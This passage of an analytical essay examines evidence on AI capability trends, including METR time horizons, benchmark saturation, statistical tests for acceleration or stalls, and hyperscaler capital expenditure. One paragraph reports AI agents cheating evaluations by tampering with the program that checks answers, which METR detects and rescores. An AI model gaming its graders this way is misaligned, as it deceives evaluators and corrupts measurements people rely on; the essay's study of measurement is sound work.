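| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

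The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Its previous estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes. In March METR corrected a statistical error, and the correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's January figures gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimates differ mostly because they start at different dates. The horizon doubled every 5 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, but every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. So does the March correction, which lowered the values for the newest models and so lengthened any doubling time that ends with them. Later estimates mostly settled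 at around four months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about time horizons. It refits METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was within that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it, so some of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 came from progress to longer tasks that were hardly more difficult. That cannot explain the later growth, from one hour to more than five between February and November 2025, because all of it was above 30 minutes.

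### The sixteen-hour ceiling

In May 2026, METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks, and the estimate depends on a few failures. Estimates were already imprecise before the notice. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans about 15 months of progress at a doubling every four months.

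Cheating makes the estimate even less stable. AI agents sometimes satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. METR uses software to look for such runs, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs with cheating, and METR considered neither figure robust. The two figures differ by a factor of about 25, which equals a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The lower figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier, so the chart would show a plateau instead of the steep jump implied by the higher figure.

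METR published a successor to the old chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks with no single right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse where the work calls for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update is evidence against a general stall up to November, though mainly for work that a computer can check.

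### Whether the tests measure the work

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Models have clearly become better at benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they have improved as much at programming, research or office work.

METR acknowledged in its 2025 summary of the time-horizon paper that models at the time could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result. At Epoch AI, Hong tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees.

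These results show that benchmarks overstate capability, but they can still measure pace accurately if the overstatement stays constant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that it is growing, which would make benchmarks overstate pace too. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that the models could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for automatic scoring, which favours tidy tasks.

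Naam's evidence is the most direct available, but the comparison of growth rates covers only four months at one company, OpenAI. What the comparison shows also depends on which tasks staff give the models. If staff give a better model harder and vaguer work, its success rate can stay flat while its capability rises. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would avoid this.

One defense of benchmarks is that they predict results on work they do not contain. The weaker evidence for this is that they predict each other. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability index score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its METR horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Both measures rely heavily on tidy tasks, however, so they could miss the same things.

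Mathematics and physics give better evidence. In the same year that models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are a company's claims about its own product, but others can check a formal proof. Success on tests therefore seems to carry over to real research where the research has checkable answers. There is much less evidence that it carries over to choosing a research question or designing an experiment, and results on METR's new tasks suggest that it does not.

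Benchmark scores also leave out cost, which can change more than the score does. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional assignments, for less than a third of the cost.

### What a year of progress or stall would look like

Rapid progress and a stall would now produce quite different results on some measures and identical results on others. The table starts from the figures for autumn 2026. The last two columns extrapolate from the rates above, and the last row is a judgement.

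| Measure | Autumn 2026 | After a year of rapid progress | After a year of stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 167 | 181 or more | 167 to 169 |
| METR 50% horizon, doubling every 4 months | at least 16 hours | at least 130 hours | no clear change |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | close to 100% | 60% to 70% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 98% | about 98% | about 98% |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks | no model meets the staff standard | some models meet it | no model meets it |

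FrontierMath Tier 4 has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not help distinguish rapid progress from stalled progress. If progress is rapid, ARC-AGI-3 will soon stop being informative too, because at one unit of log odds a month the best score would pass 95% within about three months. METR's old set of tasks cannot distinguish a 16-hour time horizon from a 130-hour one, so the time-horizon row depends entirely on the longer tasks.

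The ECI is harder to saturate because Epoch AI can keep adding tests, but it can still flatten if too few of them are difficult. In the example at the start of this section, a model already scoring 98% gains less than two points from a whole further unit of capability, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Ho and colleagues' fitting method also includes a small penalty on extreme values, which pulls estimates towards the middle wherever the scores carry little information. If every test in the index were close to saturation, better models would get nearly the same ECI score as their predecessors, and progress would appear to have stalled when it had not.

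Widening intervals around the scores give some warning that the tests have become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI's 90% interval was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Some of the widening comes from the scale, since Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150 and uncertainty grows with distance from a fixed point. The hardest tests in the index are a better check. If the best models have been stuck at 20% on them for a year, capability has probably stalled, at least for that kind of task. If they are at 95%, a flat index score is almost no evidence of a stall, and only a harder test given to both old and new models can show whether capability has stalled.

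A gap in publication can also look like a plateau. METR does not test every model, and it added none to its public chart between 8 May and mid-August 2026, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Outsiders also see only the models that companies choose to release. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single jump followed by the old pace, while its unreleased ones show a steeper slope. METR had access to those unreleased models for a study in autumn 2026. It found that progress on Anthropic's own index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that this index, too, consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain.

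## How soon a change of pace shows in capability data

In a December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested how long a sudden acceleration would stay hidden in noisy benchmark scores. They used simulated models so they would know exactly when the pace had changed.

### A doubling in simulated data

In a typical simulation, 600 models come out at random dates over ten years. Their capability rises linearly by about 0.55 units a year, with some random scatter. This is the pace the researchers had found for real frontier models. At the start of 2027, the pace jumps to 2, 4 or 8 times the old one, either for every model or for a quarter of them. The difficulty of 30 simulated benchmarks keeps rising at the old pace. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

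The researchers then estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, using the method behind the ECI. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the leading models and let the date of the bend vary in the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded a set multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise, the researchers detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began if all models had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The researchers were surprised that detection time changed little whether the pace rose to 2, 4 or 8 times the old one.

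A doubled pace adds 0.55 units a year, so after three months new models are about 0.14 units above the old trend line. The scatter in the paper's example has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, and about 15 models come out in that time, so it is plausible to detect the change within three months.

Real frontier scores are now less precise than the simulated ones. On the ECI scale, 0.05 units is about 1.2 points, while Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points. The formula in the paper's appendix also adds scatter only to models from before the change. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked that way, the later models fell exactly on the trend line, which made the change easier to detect than it would be in practice.

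### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on simulated data in which the pace never changed. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They don't report how often it misses a real acceleration. If it never missed one, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the highest possible value. The table applies this maximum to someone who gave a doubling a 25% chance beforehand.

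| False-alarm rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Belief after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7.1 | 70% |
| 38% | 2.6 | 47% |
| 54% | 1.9 | 38% |

At the average false-alarm rate, a doubling is still slightly less likely than not after an alarm, even if the detector catches every real doubling. Silence can be more informative. If the detector caught 80% of real doublings, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.62, or about 0.32, and would lower the 25% belief to 10%. An alarm would raise it only to 41%.

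Rerunning the test after every new model also raises the chance of a false alarm. Successive runs share nearly all their data, so a second alarm in a row adds little evidence to the first. The researchers call their own procedure ad hoc and recommend trying statistical methods designed for repeated testing.

### The bend of April 2024

On real scores, the procedure finds a bend in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the bend and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2, so the detector would have missed the clearest change of pace in the record. The bend also comes about five months before the first reasoning models, which the researchers consider the likely reason for the faster growth. Either the fitted date is months off or something else had already sped up progress.

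Analysts took much longer to find this change than the simulation suggests. Kwa and colleagues noted in March 2025, almost a year after the change, that METR's doubling time might have shortened from 7 months to 4 during 2024. The paper by Ho and colleagues came out 20 months after the change.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question after two years with a stricter test. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, to the data up to a given date. It scored each curve mainly on its predictions for the next six months, then repeated the process with later cutoff dates. Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two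 to three times as steeply.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The acceleration may therefore be limited to programming and mathematics.

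### An alarm in April 2026

Anthropic has since applied the bend test to its own models. It computes a private version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card (a technical report on the new model), Anthropic reported that the slope had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the bend.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the slopes behind this range. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it bends at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but the later slope depends on a single new model. The essay estimates from the chart a gain of about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the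 implied pace would have been a third lower.

The test fits a line with one bend, so it registers a sudden jump followed by growth at the old rate as a steeper slope. The next releases suggested a jump. Claude Opus 4.7's system card, as quoted by a commenter under the essay, puts that model 1.0 point above the old trend and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. TheZvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the difference to Mythos Preview's larger size. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that the pattern was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

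Anthropic's intervals support a weaker conclusion. The table extends Mythos Preview's April score of 158.9 at the old slope of 13.6 points a year and at the two steeper slopes.

| Model | At 13.6 a year | At 28.8 | At 67.4 | Measured, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 163.9 | 170.5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 162.9 | 167.4 | 178.8 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) |

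The June result practically rules out the steepest slope but is compatible with a doubled one. The doubled slope does not reach the edge of the interval until Claude Opus 5, three and a half months after the alarm. Even this comparison treats Mythos Preview's score as exact, although its interval runs from 156.2 to 162.8. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not read Claude Opus 5 as a further change of slope.

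METR's autumn 2026 study of this index estimated a speed-up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. A single jump of 5.8 points, crudely averaged over a year, would give a factor of only about 1.4, so some of the speed-up may have continued after the jump, at least inside the company. Getting an interval that clearly excludes an unchanged pace took about a year of data and access to private models.

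### A curve with a ceiling

METR's time horizons have also served as evidence that progress is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the 15 models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the logistic function, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are fitted parameters. The inflection is the date when the horizon's monthly gains stop growing and start shrinking. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, before their data ended.

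The date depends heavily on how the fit measures errors. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. For example, a curve might predict 7 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, and 152 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was then 137. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of 2 and the second by 11%. The GPT-5 error counts 18 times as much as the GPT-4 error in squared minutes, but the GPT-4 error counts more than 40 times as much in squared logarithms. A fit in minutes therefore follows the most recent models closely and is almost unaffected by the early years. The sigmoid fits the data since late 2024 very well because its middle is nearly straight and the horizon had risen by a roughly constant number of minutes per month over that period.

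The sigmoid has a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the sigmoid because it has an extra parameter and, unlike the exponential, was fitted to minimise this kind of error. The paper acknowledges that different fitting methods make such comparisons unfair, and that the curves were judged on the same data they were fitted to.

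They do not state the sigmoid's ceiling, γ, but it is twice the horizon at the inflection, where σ equals one half. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour in February 2025 and GPT-5's at 137 minutes in August. A straight line between them gives 108 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.6 hours. The reported error allows a miss of at most 20 minutes on any one model, so the curve was at most 157 minutes in August. It was still rising then, so the horizon at the inflection was lower than that, and the ceiling could not be above about 5.2 hours.

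GPT-5's value is 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks and 137 minutes on the older ones. Scaling the ceiling by that ratio gives about 5.6 hours on the newer tasks, with an upper limit of 8.2 hours.

- Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), at 5.3 hours, still fits under the ceiling.
- Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), at about 12 hours, is above even the upper limit, although its wide interval extends below it.
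- Claude Mythos Preview (tested in March 2026), at 16 hours or more, leaves little room for doubt.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, four days before the paper's date. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* therefore lists the paper first among its examples of forecasters wrongly expecting a trend to flatten.

That criticism applies to the simple sigmoid. The paper also proposes a two-part model, in which the horizon is the product of base capability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. It proves that a product of several staggered sigmoids keeps growing until the last one levels off, although the growth rate falls. On this view, new breakthroughs have kept the exponential going, and it will end if they stop coming. In the fitted model, base capability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The model's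 projection resembles METR's exponential until about July 2026.

The projected level was too low by then. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 11 hours by early July, but Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours in March. It is not yet clear whether the predicted flattening will occur. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection, so with both inflections past, the horizon could grow by less than a factor of 4 from its June 2026 level. If it continues to double every four months, it will break that limit in February 2027, and METR may be able to measure this with its longer tasks.

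Ge and colleagues call their account a competing hypothesis because they think continued exponential growth is also plausible and the data alone cannot rule out either. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Their argument about fragility still holds even though their ceiling proved wrong, because the choice between fitting minutes and fitting logarithms moved the inflection by years.

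Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who do not claim to understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a t-year-old trend has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within the next s years. Counting from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years. But the essay counts from the last change in a trend's shape. For AI, that is the bend of April 2024, which makes the trend about two and a half years old and doubles the chance to 44%. The rule covers changes in either direction, so the 44% includes the chance of a further acceleration.

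### A plateau or a gap between releases

A stall is harder to detect with these methods than an acceleration. Analysts often keep only the models that set a record, and a stall produces no records, so the chart has no new points until it ends. Epoch AI tried two ways to fill the gaps. Carrying the best score forward day by day makes a plateau visible, but more frequent releases look like faster progress. Drawing a line from each record to the next avoids this, but turns a plateau into a gentle slope once the next record arrives.

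Knowing how long models usually hold the lead helps to distinguish a plateau from an ordinary gap between new leaders. No lead on the ECI since GPT-4's has lasted much more than three months, so at least nine models must have held first place in the two and a half years to September 2026. If the pace of progress and the companies' release habits stay the same, the chance that the next lead outlasts all of those is at most 1 in 10. Four months without a new leader would be a fairly strong sign that the pace of progress or the companies' release habits had changed.

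Record scores can also rise during a stall just because more models are tested. If companies release ten equally capable models and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, which is far less than the error in their scores.

The size of the gain is a better sign of a change of pace than the number of records. With a standard error of 2 points per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points. The table shows how long a new pace must last before the expected score differs by twice that much from what the current trend of 14 points a year would give.

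| New pace | Points a year | Months until the difference reaches 5.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the trend | 70 | 1.2 |
| Twice the trend | 28 | 4.9 |
| Half the trend | 7 | 9.7 |
| Complete stall | 0 | 4.9 |

Waiting for the next release can add up to three months. More models on either side of the change would shorten the wait, which is how the simulation detected a doubling in two to three months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the companies' safety rules, tests for a break in the trend by comparing a company's newest frontier model with its predecessor. By this arithmetic, a comparison over three months could confirm one threshold in the paper, progress at five times the trend for at least three months, but not the doubling in Anthropic's own rules.

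GPT-4's long lead shows how late a stall can be detected. At the average pace of that period, about 8 points a year, the shortfall would have reached 5.7 points after eight and a half months. An observer with today's index could have identified the stall at the end of November 2023, and by April 2024 progress was already faster than before.

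## Capital expenditure on AI infrastructure

Capital expenditure (capex) on AI infrastructure pays mainly for the chips, data centres and power equipment that companies will use to train and run their next models, whereas capability scores describe models they have already built. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud data centres. They publish their capex about a month after each quarter ends, but they made the spending decisions much earlier.

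### From approval to a released model

When a cloud company's board approves AI spending, the company first places orders, which do not yet count as capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. These commitments run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

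The chips and servers arrive next, and companies book capex at about the time they receive them. ServerNews (2026) reports that Amazon has arranged a credit line of about $80 billion for equipment deliveries, which it can use from the first quarter of 2027 to the third quarter of 2028. Amazon was therefore arranging financing between a few months and almost two years ahead of deliveries.

New buildings take longer. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on the Texas project in 2028 and the Louisiana project in 2029.

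On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it had cut the time between receiving new AI chips and putting them to use in its largest regions by nearly half within a year. It cut that time by about another 20% in the following quarter, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*.

Training and testing come last. GPT-4 took about three months to train. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

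As a rough estimate, chips ordered for an existing building can contribute to a released model nine months to two years after the order, while a new building takes two to four years or more. Companies book the capital expenditure at some point between the order and the model's release. The record spending of the third quarter of 2026 therefore reflects what executives believed between about 2023 and early 2026, and it pays for models that will mostly appear in 2027 or later.

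Only a small part of this spending goes into training the best models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. Most of the rest runs existing models for customers or supports smaller experiments. A developer could therefore train a much larger model by reassigning chips it already has, and capex could double without any model getting better.

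### The series and its traps

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Fitzgerald, that is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Other counts include Oracle. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026) puts the five companies' 2025 spending at about $448 billion. NDTV Profit (2026) reports ICICI Bank's projection for 2027, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports Bank of America's.

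| Year | Companies counted | Capex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four | about $250 billion | Fitzgerald |
| 2025 | Four and Oracle | about $448 billion | GlobalCapital |
| 2026, company forecasts in October | Four | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| 2026, estimate | Four and Oracle | $775 billion | GlobalCapital |
| 2027, ICICI Bank | Four and Oracle | $1,069 billion | NDTV Profit |
| 2027, Bank of America | "Hyperscalers" | $1,163 billion | LaC News24 |

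The totals for the four companies cover calendar years. Those that include Oracle mix periods slightly, because its fiscal year ends in May. Oracle expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If it spent no more than that in 2025, the other four spent at least $400 billion that year, so their capex rose by at least 60% in 2025 and by up to about 80% in 2026. ICICI Bank expects growth of 47% in 2027, so growth could slow sharply even in a year when spending passes a trillion dollars.

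Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, and press reports differ on which year its latest forecast of $170 billion covers. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) links the figure to fiscal 2027 in one place and calendar 2027 in another. Microsoft's quarterly figures suggest that the forecast covers calendar 2026. The company spent $41 billion from April to June and $45 billion from July to September, and it expects to spend over $50 billion from October to December. That leaves about $34 billion for January to March, which fits the trend. A forecast of $170 billion would be too low for fiscal 2027, since the first half alone comes to over $95 billion and Microsoft expects spending to accelerate in the second.

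Microsoft's capex forecast also fell twice in 2026, by a total of about $20 billion, without any reported weakening of demand. In July it dropped from about $190 billion to $175 billion after the company extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, this change meant that more of its leases counted as operating leases, which are not included in capex. In October the company cut the forecast by another $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with computing capacity, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026).

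Quarterly figures for single companies are even noisier. Amazon spent about $77 billion in the third quarter, and its full-year forecast of $220 billion implies about $44 billion in the fourth, a drop of over 40%. Meta's forecast implies a rise of 41% to 70%. The four companies together would spend $205–225 billion, close to the third quarter's total, so their combined spending is a much steadier indicator than any one company's.

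### When spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in after running costs. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow, which the company can use for dividends, share buybacks or savings. ICICI Bank puts the five companies' capex at a little over a third of operating cash flow in 2018–2021, 45% in 2022–2025, 90% in 2026 and 104% in 2027. The 45% average covers a period of steep growth, since Bank of America puts 2025 alone at 65%.

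Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, about 100% of their $498 billion in operating cash flow, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The ratio was 64% a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and $18.6 billion at Microsoft.

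Alphabet is the clearest case, with capex of $51.4 billion, or 121% of its $42.3 billion operating cash flow, based on figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Without a $5.2 billion European fine, which reduced the cash flow, the ratio would have been 108%. The previous quarter was Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

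A company whose capital expenditure exceeds its operating cash flow can cover the gap by drawing on savings, stopping share buybacks, selling new shares or borrowing. Alphabet held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, enough to cover a shortfall of $9 billion a quarter for seven years. Alphabet and Meta together bought back over $66 billion of their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026. Alphabet also raised $41 billion in the third quarter by selling bonds and shares.

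Near 100%, however, small differences in spending cause large differences in the outside funding companies need. Bank of America's capex estimate for 2027 is only 9% higher than ICICI Bank's, but it implies a cash shortfall of $163 billion, about four times the $41 billion implied by ICICI Bank's ratio.

When a company pays for data centres out of its own cash flow, its spending depends mostly on what its executives believe. Once it needs outside money, lenders and shareholders have to agree. They might react to a stall sooner than executives who have staked their reputations on AI, but they might also withhold money because interest rates have risen or other borrowers pay more, even while models improve as fast as ever. A fall in capex would then be weaker evidence of a stall than it was when the companies financed themselves.

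### Level, growth, forecasts and orders

Capital expenditure can be tracked through the level of spending, its growth rate, changes in the companies' forecasts, and orders, including cancelled ones. These four measures would respond to a stall at very different times, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company spends 70 on chips and 30 on buildings each quarter. Chips arrive three quarters after they are ordered and buildings after eight, and orders for both have been growing by 15% a quarter. The executives now conclude that AI has stalled and stop raising their orders.

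For three quarters, spending rises from 100 to 152, as it would have done anyway. The effect first shows in the fourth quarter, when spending reaches 159 instead of 175, and growth over the year is 59% instead of 75%. Spending keeps rising for another year, to 198, because buildings ordered earlier are still under construction. It falls only if the company cuts its orders. If the company had halved its chip orders, total spending would have dropped by about 30% in the fourth quarter.

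| Reading | Autumn 2026, four companies | First response after executives freeze orders | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | $924 billion in commitments at Alphabet alone | At once, but mostly out of public view | Shortages, changes of supplier |
| Forecasts | $720–740 billion for 2026, flat since July | At the next earnings call or in January | Accounting rules, late deliveries |
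| Growth rate | 84% over a year | After four quarters | Delivery dates, prices |
| Level | Over $210 billion in a quarter, a record | No fall while orders hold steady | Higher prices for chips and memory |

Orders respond before forecasts do, but forecasts are the first indicator that outsiders can reliably see. A forecast is most informative when it differs from what analysts already expected. In July, Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast to $195–205 billion, above the $187.8 billion that analysts had expected (S&P Global, 2026), which was new evidence that its plans had grown. A 2026 forecast published in late October covers only two more months of decisions, so the flat total since July is weak evidence either way. The 2027 forecasts, which companies usually give in late January or early February, will be much more useful. So far, Amazon has promised to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet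 has said that its capex will "increase significantly".

How quickly the companies could cut back is disputed. In July, an analyst asked Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, how the company would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She answered that Microsoft could slow its chip purchases, because chips have short lead times, and delay much of its construction. Chips and other short-lived equipment made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex by the third quarter, up from half the year before, according to UDN. Hood had reason to reassure investors, but this shift should still help Microsoft cut spending faster. Alphabet's commitments of over a trillion dollars suggest it has less freedom to cut back, although outsiders cannot tell how many of them it could cancel or resell.

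Executives would also have good reasons to keep ordering infrastructure after a stall. By the end of June, Microsoft's customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future services, with an average duration of 2.3 years, and demand exceeded its capacity. If models were weaker than expected, this unmet demand would shrink first. Microsoft would still need new data centres until it was gone, even if its executives no longer expected further progress.

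### The telecoms boom

The American telecoms boom of the late 1990s gives a rough test of this ordering. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country, and many people justified the expense by repeating that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That had been about right in 1995 and 1996. In 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T published estimates that traffic was doubling only about once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than 12-fold in a year, so the popular claim overstated each year's growth by a factor of about 6.

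Telecoms companies nevertheless kept raising their capex until 2000, two years after the correction and about four years after traffic growth had slowed. Share prices began to fall in March 2000, and equipment orders collapsed the following winter. The chief executive of Cisco, which made network hardware, was still publicly optimistic in December 2000. In early 2001, the company's revenue fell about 30% in a single quarter, and it wrote off over $2 billion of unsold inventory. American telecoms capex fell by roughly half over the next few years.

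Orders fell before spending did, as in the example. But at this supplier, management's public statements changed later than orders did, which counts against relying on forecasts alone. More importantly, buyers cut their orders years late, when investors stopped providing money and long after the traffic figures had been published. If AI followed the same course, capex could stay high for two years or more after a stall.

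The comparison with telecoms is imperfect. Many telecoms companies had little profit and depended on borrowed money from the start, while the largest AI spenders could continue for years with the cash they earn. But AI companies have to keep deciding whether to buy replacements, because Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, whereas cable lasts for decades. The telecoms boom is also a precedent for disappointing demand rather than for a technical plateau, since engineers kept finding ways to send more data through each fibre, which is partly why so much cable lay unused.

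The executives know such precedents. On the July call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that "all of us are reading this 1873", apparently referring to the year an American railway boom ended in a banking panic. That boom, too, ended when a financier could no longer sell railway bonds.

### Limits around 2030

Spending cannot keep growing at its rate since 2024 for much longer. If the four companies' capex kept growing by 80% a year from about $730 billion in 2026, it would reach $7.7 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. ICICI Bank projects that capex for the five companies will level off at about $1.2 trillion a year from 2028.

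The supply of AI chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for the largest runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, while the world's stock of leading AI chips grows by a factor of 2.3, so a single run needs a larger share of the stock every year. Starting from 2.5% in 2025, and if runs do not get longer, that share would reach 40% in 2030 if computing power grows by a factor of 4 a year, and would exceed 100% if it grows by a factor of 5. No developer controls that much of the stock. Epoch AI still concludes that the trend can probably continue to 2030, when it expects the largest models to use 1,000 times the computing power of those in 2025 and to need chips costing about $200 billion, which is roughly Alphabet's total capex for 2026.

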